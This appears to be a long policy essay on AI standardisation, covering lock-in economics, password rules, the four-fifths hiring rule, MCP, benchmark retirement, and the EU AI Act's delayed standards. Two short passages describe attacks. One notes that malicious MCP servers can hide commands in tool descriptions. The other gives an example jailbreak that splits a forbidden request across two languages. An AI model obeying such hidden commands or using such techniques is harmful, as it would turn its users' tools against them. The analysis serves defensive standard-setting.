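The developers can sometimes escape an inferior standard without help from the law. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that an industry would not stay trapped in one if its firms had the same preferences and full information. In the example, a developer who switches first can predict that the other will follow, since following yields 5 and staying behind yields 2. Lock-in becomes possible when firms are unsure whether others will follow. The first developer then expects to gain from switching only if it thinks the other is more than 50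 percent likely to follow.

Delay is another obstacle. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) found that when a change has to be gradual, early switchers bear a disproportionate share of the temporary cost of incompatibility. If the figures in the table are yearly benefits and both developers plan ten years ahead, the first to switch gains overall only if the other follows within five years. The paper also describes the opposite danger, that an industry moves too eagerly to a new standard and strands users of the old one.

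A committee can help with the problem of who moves first. In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) treat standardisation committees as a way for firms to negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. If the two developers met and agreed to switch together, both would gain. So in the left-hand column of the table, where the law rewards neither test, a standards body would cure lock-in. In the middle column it would not help, because the developers have nothing to agree on.

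Tests also differ from keyboards in that a typist can use only one layout at a time, while a developer can run both tests. A developer who does this while the other stays with the old test gets 3 for the better test and 2 for comparability, minus the extra cost of running the second test. This beats the original 4 as long as the extra cost is below 1. The condition is the same when the law rewards the old test, since the developer keeps the 1.5. A standard that requires a poor test therefore wastes money but does not stop anyone from adding a good one, unless the testing budget is already spent. A standard that prescribes how to build or run a system is more dangerous, because developers often can't both follow it and do the opposite.

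### How good the historical evidence is

The keyboard story is weaker than its fame suggests. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to its main rival, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on experiments from the 1940s in which the US Navy reported that retraining a typist on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

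Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy study, they write in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a 75 percent gain, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY improved by 28 percent. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and, by one expert's account, ran the experiment himself.

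Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies putting it at 2 to 6 percent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. Kay (2013) argues in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY was a highly efficient solution to the problems of its time. Puffert accepts that retraining typists would cost more than it gained, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing instruction helped QWERTY win. David had warned that a single story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

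Liebowitz and Margolis count an outcome as a real failure only if fixing it would cost less than the benefit. This test is reasonable for a government considering whether to replace an existing standard, but less useful to a committee about to write the first one. If switching will be too expensive later, the committee has more reason to be careful now.

British coal wagons are a better example for the opponents of early standards. The economist Thorstein Veblen complained in 1915 that they were too small, but they stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and coal mines after the Second World War. Puffert reports an estimate by Scott that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But the railways could save little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, many of which belonged to the mines. Regulations also required the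 railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. These rules had protected wagon owners from unfair treatment in the nineteenth century, but they stayed in force after they were no longer needed. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, although Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries.

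### Password rules

Computer security offers a closer comparison with AI. In 2003 Bill Burr, then at NIST, wrote an eight-page appendix on passwords for guidelines that NIST published in 2004. His two main recommendations were that a password should mix different kinds of character and that users should change it every 90 days (Reilly, 2017, *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*).

Burr knew that he lacked good data on how people choose passwords. In the appendix, he called his estimates of password strength rough and predicted some of the shortcuts users would take. Organisations still turned the appendix's advice into firm policy. A user could satisfy the rules with "Password1!" and change it to "Password2!" 90 days later, and an attacker who had seen the first could easily guess the second.

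Researchers later learned from collections of leaked passwords what people really did. The British authorities issued new advice in 2015, and NIST's complete rewrite in June 2017 was largely similar, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. NIST now advised against requiring mixtures of characters or routine password changes. Burr, by then 72 and retired, told a reporter, "Much of what I did I now regret."

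He may have been too harsh. Sophos News (2017), a security company's news site, defended the advice as reasonable for 2003, when many people chose passwords such as "password123". On this view, the rules helped at first, and the damage came from keeping them for more than a decade. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many break-ins the rules caused or prevented, so the case is strong evidence that a rough first attempt can last but weaker evidence of how much harm it did.

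The old password rules also remained in another standard after NIST advised against them in 2017. Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments, was published in 2024 and still required passwords to contain both letters and digits. Where a password was the only protection, the standard also required changing it every 90 days unless the company continuously assessed the security of its accounts. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) turned NIST's earlier advice into a prohibition on both practices. A company that wants to follow NIST may therefore have to justify its password rules to its card-payment auditor.

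Even this latest revision took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments (NIST, 2025), although NIST is a single national agency that doesn't need other countries' consent.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, US federal agencies issued guidelines on fair hiring that included a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. An investigator takes the share of one group's applicants who were hired and divides it by the same share for the group with the highest hiring rate. If the result is below four-fifths, or 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence that the hiring procedure puts the first group at a disadvantage.

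The rule is easy to apply but can mislead. Suppose an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.6, so the employer fails, although a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. A much larger employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.82, so it passes, although chance could hardly explain a gap of 900 people. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the applicants could do the job, so an employer who hired by lottery would usually pass if enough people applied.

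The guidelines warn about small samples and say that differences can matter even when the ratio is above 0.8. As with the password rules, people copied the number more readily than the warnings.

The rule reached hiring software largely through the law. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2025). Under the city's detailed rules, the auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the federal guidelines. The rules set no pass mark, but an employer's lawyer is likely to see a ratio of 0.79, just below the federal four-fifths threshold, as a sign of possible discrimination. The rules also take their categories of sex and race from a federal reporting form, so an audit can meet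 them without examining age or disability.

In May 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applied the four-fifths rule to hiring algorithms as well, but noted that it was only a rule of thumb. The measure may spread further. Wasi and colleagues have proposed an AI label that would let developers choose from measures including disparate impact, which rests on the same comparison. Developers would have to document the limits of their choice.

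It's hard to tell whether this is lock-in or the survival of a useful tool. The ratio needs little data, and anyone can check the arithmetic. New York might have found it much harder to require audits if it had first had to settle on the best measure of fairness. Auditors are also free to calculate other measures. The main danger is that vendors adjust their software until the ratio rises above 0.8 and then stop checking for unfairness, which leaves the applicants it wrongly rejects no better off.

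### An interface that came before its security rules

Markets can cause lock-in as well as committees, though opponents of formal standards sometimes write as if committees were the main cause. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface through which AI applications can use outside tools and data, such as a company's files or calendar. A program that offers such a tool is called an MCP server, and its developer can connect it to any application that supports the protocol. MCP therefore becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as Remington's keyboard did, and it spread before any standards body had approved it.

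The first version of MCP contained general principles on consent and safety, but no standard way for a server to check who was connecting to it over the internet. Developers started building servers anyway. A new version in March 2025, the month OpenAI announced its support for MCP, added an optional procedure for this check. A compulsory check would have cut off servers that already worked without one. In June, another version tightened the procedure to make it harder for a malicious server to obtain a digital pass and use it on a different server.

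Some weaknesses are harder to repair. An MCP server describes its tools in ordinary text, which the model reads along with its other instructions. A malicious server can hide commands in a description, and no login procedure prevents this. Removing the weakness from the protocol would mean changing how applications and servers exchange descriptions, and a great many of them already depend on the current method.

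A formal standard would probably not have done better. MCP went through three revisions in its first year, whereas an ISO or IEC project has up to 36 months to reach the approval stage. If a committee had started work in November 2024, developers would almost certainly have adopted something else in the meantime, perhaps several incompatible interfaces with different security flaws. A security review before release would have helped, and neither a company nor a committee needs a finished international standard to conduct one.

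### How quickly OpenAI dropped two benchmarks

Some de facto standards are easy to leave. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, became a common way to compare how well models write software. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent of these (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

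OpenAI turned to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, but withdrew its support for that test too in July. It had abandoned two benchmarks in about five months, while the default ballots and comment periods alone take almost nine months for a single ISO or IEC standard.

OpenAI could move this fast because no law rewarded a good score on either benchmark and the company lost nothing by running other tests. Developers also have good reason to complain about faulty tests that reject correct solutions, because those tests lower their models' scores. It would be more impressive if a company dropped a test that made its product look safer than it was.

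Such speed also causes problems. A buyer can't tell whether a model has improved since last year by comparing scores from two different tests, which is the stranding that Farrell and Saloner describe. OpenAI's decision also applied only to OpenAI, so other developers could still advertise their results on the old benchmark. A regulator would struggle to base a safety requirement on a test that its main users might drop at any time. The slow procedures of standards bodies give outsiders notice and a chance to object, but they also keep a faulty test in place for longer.

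### When to wait

Whether an early standard does more good than harm depends on how much harm it prevents right away and how long it delays something better. Suppose untested chatbots cause 100 serious incidents a year. An early standard would prevent 20 of these each year from the start. Without it, developers would use no test for three years and then adopt a better one that prevents 50 a year. The early standard would therefore prevent 60 incidents in the first three years. After that, 30 more incidents would happen for every year that developers kept using it instead of the better test. The early standard would do more good than harm if it delayed the change by less than two years.

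An ordinary revision may take three years, and legal force tends to lengthen the delay because the law may have to change as well. With these figures, even a well-run revision that began only when the better test appeared would come too late. But if the better test were ten years away instead of three, the early standard would prevent 200 incidents, and it would take a delay of more than six years to cancel that benefit. Those who want to wait therefore need some reason to think that better methods will arrive soon.

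If the test measures the wrong thing, the standard prevents no incidents and so has no early gains to set against the delay. It may also do harm straight away if buyers trust the score and become less careful. Political pressure makes this kind of mistake more likely. Puffert describes Cowan's argument that, during the Cold War, governments rushed a submarine reactor design into civilian use to show that nuclear technology had peaceful purposes. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice for new plants, although other designs might have turned out better with the same effort.

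Delaying a standard can do harm, as it did with railways, where early agreement on almost any track width would have been better than the mix that was built. Most railways use a distance between the rails of 4 feet 8½ inches, which George Stephenson took from a coal tramway near Newcastle. Many engineers today would prefer a wider track, but do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. The lack of a common width caused far greater losses. By the 1870s North America had six widths in common use, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Spain has a different width from France, and converting its network would cost an estimated $5 billion.

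Track width is an interface, however, and most of its value comes from everyone using the same width. This also applies to a form for reporting AI incidents, or a rule that developers must state which version of a model they tested. Even a clumsy common format lets people combine their records, and they can add fields later. A safety threshold is different, because if a common threshold is set in the wrong place, everyone who relies on it is falsely reassured. If a law had made a score on SWE-bench Verified the pass mark for programming tools in 2025, developers would have had to keep reporting that score even after OpenAI showed in February 2026 that many of the benchmark's problems were faulty.

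## Ways of writing standards that leave room for better practice

A committee cannot know in advance which of its tests will prove faulty, but it can limit how much of its text depends on them. For example, it can require a result instead of a procedure, or put the details in a document that is easier to change. These methods reduce the risk of lock-in, but they usually make it harder for an auditor to tell whether a developer has complied.

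### Fifty interviews about what standards bodies do well

Before a committee chooses its wording, it has to decide which subjects to cover. Roberts and Ziosi studied this choice through one case, fairness in large language models. They picked fairness because it was a relatively mature subject that the newest models had complicated.

Roberts and Ziosi selected their 50 experts by maximum variation sampling, which means they deliberately chose people with different positions and interests. They did this because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution writing more of them. Some of the experts wrote standards at the established bodies, some worked for competing institutions such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or industry.

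The experts generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer, but they described four difficulties. One was the weak incentive to adopt AI standards. The number of competing documents made this worse and left some people feeling overwhelmed.

Another difficulty was that fairness depends on values, while standards bodies are used to settling disputes on technical grounds. One ISO/IEC report avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. Values also differ between countries. According to one expert, UK equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard based on the American four-fifths rule.

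The experts also worried that small companies, civil society groups and people from poorer countries often lack the time and money to take part. One expert estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Bringing in more people also caused problems, because those who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had almost settled.

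The last difficulty was that the technology was complex and changing quickly. Researchers know several ways to reduce bias in a program that sorts job applicants, because they can count how many people from each group it selects. Bias is harder to count in the references that a language model writes for those applicants. Committees wrote many existing standards for programs that sort, and the experts thought the committees' procedures were too slow for the newest problems.

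Roberts and Ziosi considered three ways to respond. Newer organisations could replace the old bodies, as in internet standards, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO largely failed. But companies needed internet standards to connect their computers, whereas they need outside pressure to adopt safety standards, and the old bodies already have ties to governments and certifiers. The old bodies could instead use their fast-track procedures more often. These are still slow compared with AI development, and the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to push through its own text.

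They therefore recommend that standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" matters, such as well-established problems and general procedures, while business consortia and government AI safety institutes write "leading-edge" specifications with detailed technical requirements. For a chatbot that screens job applicants, a standards body might require the developer to test for unfair treatment before each release and keep the results. A consortium such as MLCommons would supply the test questions and scoring rules, and update them as the models changed.

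### What the interviews can establish

Interviews are a sensible way to study standards bodies, because the public record rarely shows who proposed or drafted a standard. They are useful for learning how the process goes wrong, such as when occasional participants reopen settled questions. A problem probably exists if people with opposing interests describe it the same way.

Interviews with a non-random sample cannot show how common a problem is. Interviews also cannot show whether standards make language models fairer, because that would require measuring the models. All 50 interviewees were experts on AI standards, so their agreement that standards have some role is weak evidence for it. An ISO research grant supported the study, and its conclusion preserves a role for ISO, although it would also keep ISO away from the most advanced work.

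The division of labour is also a proposal by Roberts and Ziosi, who did not observe its results. They caution that their case does not represent all of AI governance. Values, for instance, probably pose less difficulty for computer security than for fairness.

Cihon has come to a similar view. Commenting on an essay by O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, he wrote that it is hard for standards to influence the most advanced developers, and that standards are most useful for spreading those developers' practices to everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested investigating a new standards body for the safety of very advanced AI, which could start and update standards very rapidly. Cihon thought such a body could well make sense.

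A general standard that leaves the details of testing to separate specifications needs a rule about which specifications count. If it requires only "an appropriate test", a developer can choose the easiest benchmark available.

### Requiring an outcome

One security standard requires a result and leaves the method open. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". An adversarial attack is an input crafted to make a model produce errors or do something its developer did not intend.

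The testing clauses in the ETSI standard require a security assessment before release but do not prescribe a method. The standard also has no list of attacks to try and no maximum success rate for attackers. A developer who discovers a better defence can therefore use it immediately, and the requirement covers attacks invented after ETSI published the standard.

The word "withstand" is a problem because it can be read so loosely that almost any developer passes, or so strictly that every developer fails, since no current chatbot resists every attack. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers apply controls.

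In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Issy Hall describes the standard's requirements as clear and testable. Hall works for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wrote the code the standard is based on. The description fits many of the clauses. For example, one requires developers to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and an auditor can confirm in minutes that they have. But the clause about withstanding attacks, which is much closer to what users care about, is among the hardest to check.

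The phrase "state of the art" causes the same problem. A standard that requires testing "in line with the state of the art" never goes out of date, because the meaning of the phrase changes with the field. But the auditor has to decide what the state of the art is at the time of the audit. Even specialists may disagree about that, so a developer can probably find one who will say its method is good enough.

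AI companies' own safety policies have had this problem. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, gives the example of OpenAI's original policy, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model provided that level of assistance. Pistillo cites UK government advice that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

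If a committee set a numerical target, such as "fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds", it would still have to write a test procedure to make the number meaningful. The result depends on who is attacking, how skilled they are and how long they keep trying, and the procedure would have to specify all of this.

### Putting the details in a separate document

A committee can keep the general requirement stable and put the procedure in a technical annex or companion document that it updates more often. EN 304 223, for example, has one companion document on implementation and another on assessing whether a system conforms. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* mentions a forthcoming report on the risks of generative AI. ETSI can revise any of these documents without changing the standard itself.

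How a standard cites another document determines whether such updates bind anyone. Under ETSI's rules, only the cited version applies if the citation gives a date or version number; otherwise, the latest version applies. A committee could therefore require developers to run the tests in a companion document, cited without a date or version number, and each new edition would change the requirement.

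ETSI did not use this option. It classes all the documents cited in EN 304 223 as informative, so developers do not have to follow them to conform. A developer could ignore a new attack described in the guide and still claim to meet the standard. The assessment document also came later than the requirements, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (January 2026) described it as still in development.

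Making the companion document compulsory would keep the tests up to date but create other problems. A small group could change the obligations of thousands of companies without the ballots that give a full standard its authority. Two certificates for the same standard could also be based on different tests if the document was revised between them, so each certificate would have to state which edition the auditor used.

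Trout and colleagues would accept frequent changes in return for precise requirements. They note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 512-fold in the 36 months that an ISO/IEC project can take to reach the approval stage, but less than twofold between quarterly revisions. These figures only illustrate the problem, because task length does not measure how quickly attacks change. Frequent revision is also expensive for small companies, which have to keep up with each edition.

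### Provisional documents

Standards bodies can also publish a document they expect to replace, such as a Technical Specification or Technical Report, and in principle learn from the companies that try it.

EN 304 223 began this way. ETSI published it as a Technical Specification in April 2025, started the procedure to make it a European standard on 8 September, and adopted it on 8 December. The provisional version gave companies an early text, but the formal procedure began after only about five months, too soon to learn whether companies that followed it suffered fewer successful attacks. For a provisional stage to serve as a trial, a committee would have to decide beforehand what evidence to collect and what results would make it change the text.

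Provisional documents are better suited to new methods. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced a Technical Specification for continuous conformity assessment, in which software automatically repeats the checks on an AI system. ETSI argued that occasional audits no longer suffice for systems that change through updates and retraining. Continuous checks would show sooner that an update had weakened a defence, but they would not reveal a new kind of attack until someone added a test for it.

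The main weakness of a provisional document is that users may forget it is provisional. Organisations turned NIST's rough password advice into firm policy, and a hospital could similarly copy a Technical Specification into a ten-year contract. A fixed expiry date helps, but if no replacement is ready in time, the committee must choose between extending a document it no longer trusts and leaving users without one.

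### Requiring a safety argument

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, described this as "standardizing the safety case" in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

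Suppose a developer claims that its car will avoid pedestrians, arguing that the car steers around any pedestrian it detects and stops if it can't. This argument works only if the car detects pedestrians, so the developer needs a further claim about detection, supported by evidence such as tests at night and in rain. UL does not prescribe the technology for detecting objects, but the developer has to argue credibly in the safety case that the vehicle will detect and classify the relevant ones.

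UL 4600 still contains something like a checklist. It lists the topics that a safety case must address, but developers can choose how to address each one. It also requires a few specific items, including a hazard log, a running record of known dangers. Koopman compared this approach to a standard that helps manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, avoid overlooking a hazard.

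This approach works well with new technology. A company that replaces its cameras with a better sensor has to revise its argument and evidence but doesn't have to wait for a new edition. UL has still revised the standard often, publishing the first edition in April 2020, the second in March 2022 and the third a year later. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the third edition extended the standard to self-driving trucks and added requirements for what a vehicle should do after an incident.

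The drawback of standards based on safety cases is that conformity provides less information about the product. According to UL, assessments emphasise whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. Such an argument can still be wrong, because its evidence makes the conclusion more likely without proving it. The developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed, so the assessor needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. Buyers also cannot compare two long safety cases as easily as two test scores.

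UL Standards & Engagement reported that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard. This shows that the approach can spread between countries with different regulators. To find out whether UL 4600 makes vehicles safer, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile for similar vehicles developed with and without it.

### One requirement written three ways

To see the differences, suppose a committee wants to require developers to test how well a chatbot resists users who try to extract harmful answers. Before release, the chatbot gives harmful answers to 10 of 2,000 known attack prompts, or 0.5 percent. A month later, someone discovers that splitting a forbidden request between two languages gets a harmful answer 40 percent of the time.

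| | Fixed procedure | Outcome | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Run the 2,000 prompts in the annex; no more than 1 percent of answers may be harmful | The chatbot shall withstand attacks, in line with the state of the art | Maintain an argument, with evidence, that attacks will rarely cause harm; review it when a new attack appears |
| Result before the new attack | Clear pass | Probably a pass | A pass if the assessor accepts the argument |
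| Result just after | Still a clear pass at 0.5 percent | Disputed | The argument is out of date until the developer revises it |
| What an auditor can check | The score | Whether experts consider the defences adequate | Whether the developer reviewed the argument, and how good the new evidence is |
| What has to change | The annex | Expert opinion about the state of the art | The developer's argument and perhaps the chatbot |

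The fixed procedure gives the clearest result but becomes outdated soonest. Any two auditors who run the test properly will get similar scores, but after the discovery those scores give buyers false reassurance. The developer can fix the weakness voluntarily, though doing so won't improve its audit result.

In principle, the outcome requirement covers the new attack from the first day, but the developer can argue that a technique published last week is not yet part of the state of the art. Auditors might disagree about whether to accept this argument, so the requirement has little force until specialists agree on how developers should respond to the attack.

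A safety argument requires the developer to respond to the discovery in writing. The developer might argue that the attack is too rare to matter. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and one in 100,000 uses the new technique, there will be 100 attempts and about 40 harmful answers a month. That might be acceptable if the answers are insults, but not if they help someone make a weapon. If the technique spreads to one conversation in 1,000, the number of harmful answers rises to about 4,000 a month.

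A good requirement would therefore make the developer state in advance what would invalidate its argument. If the developer set the limit at 100 harmful answers a month and 40 percent of attacks succeeded, the chatbot would reach the limit at 250 attacks a month, or one in every 40,000 conversations. An auditor could then check the monitoring records against that figure. The developer would still choose the limit itself, and the records would omit any attacks that its monitoring failed to detect.

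The three forms work better together than alone. A short fixed test would set a minimum that every buyer could understand. An outside institution would keep a list of newly discovered types of attack, and developers would have to test against each one within, say, 30 days of it being listed. The safety argument would cover the remaining risks.

If the institution updated its list every three months and attacks appeared at random times, a new attack would be listed after six weeks on average. If the committee instead revised the standard every three years, the average delay would be 18 months. The list could also help attackers, so the institution might publish only a general description of each technique and give the working prompts to developers and auditors in confidence.

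### Drafts that begin outside the committee

A standard can also go out of date because it takes too long to write. NIST began its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 after hearing two complaints that are hard to address together: AI standards take too long, and too few kinds of people help write them. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes and revises a full draft, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal.

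NIST offered four topics and chose two: the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing of AI. It published its first full draft on documentation in July 2026 and accepted comments until 16 September. After revision, the document will go to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, the usual ballots will follow. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect NIST to contribute heavily at that stage but to be "just one voice among many".

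People can comment by email without joining a national committee or learning its procedures, and SC 42 would start from a complete text. But the commenters get no vote, and the committee can rewrite their contributions. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them meaningful influence. It is too early to say whether the project saves time. NIST took 16 months to publish its first full draft, so the project will save time only if it shortens the committee's work by more than the total time NIST spends.

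NIST has mostly kept to settled subjects, much as Roberts and Ziosi recommend. The testing draft will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific test methods. The documentation draft sets a fairly firm format, with templates listing the facts a developer should publish about a dataset or model, but most of its advice on how to collect those facts is optional. Others can extend the templates through "profiles", so hospitals could add fields about patient data without changing the common core.

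Amironesei and Dunietz exclude whole AI systems because they consider documentation at that level less mature, but this caution leaves an important gap. Their definition of a model also leaves out separate filters that check the model's answers. A developer could therefore complete the template without describing such a filter, even though it is one of the main defences against attack for many chatbots.

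### From a government code to a European standard

EN 304 223 took a faster route because the UK government had already written the text and consulted on it. DSIT asked for views on a draft code in 2024 and received 123 responses. Its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that 80 percent of respondents supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 percent. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* came out on 31 January 2025, and the European standard based on it followed just over ten months later.

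The process was fast even though the national standards organisations still consulted and voted before ETSI adopted the text. The main drawback is that one government's view of the problem shaped the text from the start. Most of the responses came from organisations, including industry associations, and their support shows that they found the principles acceptable but is not evidence that the principles prevent attacks.

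The UK also gave up some flexibility. A government can revise a voluntary code whenever it likes, but DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* commits the UK to updating the text to match ETSI's standard. If British officials later find a better way to deal with a new threat, they will have to persuade ETSI to change the standard or let the two texts diverge.

### AI safety institutes as suppliers of technical content

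The fast-changing parts of a standard need an author with technical skill and some public authority. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed in 2024 that government AI safety institutes write these parts. The institutes employ technical experts, already cooperate across borders, and can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. They also don't depend on income from selling standards, as ISO and IEC partly do.

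The proposal has three versions, which could operate side by side. In the first, the institutes of the like-minded countries that originally signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI would agree on matters such as safety thresholds. This would be fast and expert, but countries outside the group might not accept the results. The second would bring together the United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories. The third and most inclusive version would work through the membership of SC 42. It would have the most legitimacy but less speed and expertise.

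The proposal gives shared interpretability methods as an example of work for the most inclusive group, which it also rates lowest for expertise and speed. This pairing is hard to defend because the methods still need basic research, as NIST recognised in its 2024 plan, and a large, slow committee is poorly placed to standardise them.

The institutes' influence on formal standards still appeared small by October 2026. Roberts and Ziosi found in 2025 that MLCommons and the Partnership on AI had formal links to the ISO/IEC committees on AI, but that the institutes' relationships with standards bodies seemed weak. The 2026 guidance on automated testing from the institutes' network is not a technical standard. EN 304 223 is the clearest recent case of a government supplying the text of an AI standard, and DSIT and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that text.

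A standard that relied on an institute for its list of attacks would also depend on that institute keeping its funding and mandate for many years. Governments can change both quickly, and the United States has already skipped one of the network's joint exercises. A committee could reduce this risk by naming a second institution to take over the list and stating which tests apply if nobody updates it.

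## What happens when a law waits for its standards

A law that relies on technical standards can be delayed when the committee writing them is late, as happened with the EU's AI Act. The Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but no harmonised standard for the Act had legal effect by then. An amendment that came into force six days before that date postponed the duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

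### From the request to the first citation

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on 22 May 2023. The European Files, a policy magazine, notes that the Act had not yet been adopted. The early request let the experts start sooner, but for the first year they were writing standards for a law whose text could still change.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays", and they missed the original deadline of 30 April 2025. On 23 June the European Commission replaced its request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which kept the same ten subjects, brought the requirements into line with the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August, 69 days later. It also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to update their work programme, so the updated plan could arrive about a week before the finished standards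 were due. CEN and CENELEC also missed the August deadline.

The draft of EN 18286, on quality management, went out for public enquiry in October 2025. That month, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. A draft that passed its enquiry vote could now go straight to publication. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it took legal effect on 14 October.

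Almost 41 months had passed since the request. The public draft took about 29 months to appear, adoption took nine more, and another three passed while the Commission decided whether to cite the standard. Faster voting could therefore have saved only a small part of that time.

Drafting was slow partly because the European Commission wanted the standards to reflect the state of the art and, where applicable, to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" for subjects including accuracy and robustness. The Commission defined the state of the art as accepted good practice based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". The two requirements are hard to combine because, for many AI systems, researchers have not yet consolidated any findings on how to measure these properties.

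The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the goals and definitions of the existing ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the EU could not save time by simply adopting it. A company can meet the standard with objectives it largely sets itself, while the Act requires it to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee reused several of the standard's clauses but rewrote them around these legal duties.

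### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is mainly for companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also includes customer expectations.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. Under the draft, it must first list the legal requirements that apply to the program and choose a way to meet each one. It can use a harmonised standard, a common specification (a set of technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), another standard or its own method. If it uses another standard or its own method, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that the program meets the requirement.

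Senior managers must make a specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. The company also needs procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers and later changes to the program. After release, it must monitor the program and report serious incidents. If it finds a fault in one of its programs, it must consider whether the others have the same fault. It must review the whole quality management system at planned intervals, and again if an investigation of a serious incident finds it was inadequate.

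Other useful practices are optional. An annex describes how to consult people an AI system could harm, but developers do not have to follow it. The draft says only that a company "can" set up a channel for staff to report concerns.

Under the draft's table of legal requirements, the presumption of conformity would cover provisions in three articles of the Act: the first paragraph of Article 17 (quality management), Article 72 (monitoring after release) and the opening sentence of Article 11 (technical documentation). The part of Article 17 about risk management counts as covered only if the company's risk management system complies with Article 9, which has its own standard. The committee revised the table for the published edition, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* still singles out Article 17 as the one with which companies now have a clearer route to compliance.

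According to the European Commission, the presumption means that public authorities have to prove that a company does not comply. For the company with the ranking program, the presumption covers its procedures for testing accuracy, but not the accuracy itself, which falls under Article 15. If an authority suspects that the program rejects too many qualified applicants, the company still has to show that the program is accurate enough, without a harmonised standard to support its case.

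CEN-CENELEC's announcement claims that EN 18286 "changes everything", but it covers only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. The draft listed the documents that were expected to cover the others ("pr" marks a draft):

| Subject still without a cited standard | Article of the AI Act | Planned document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 |
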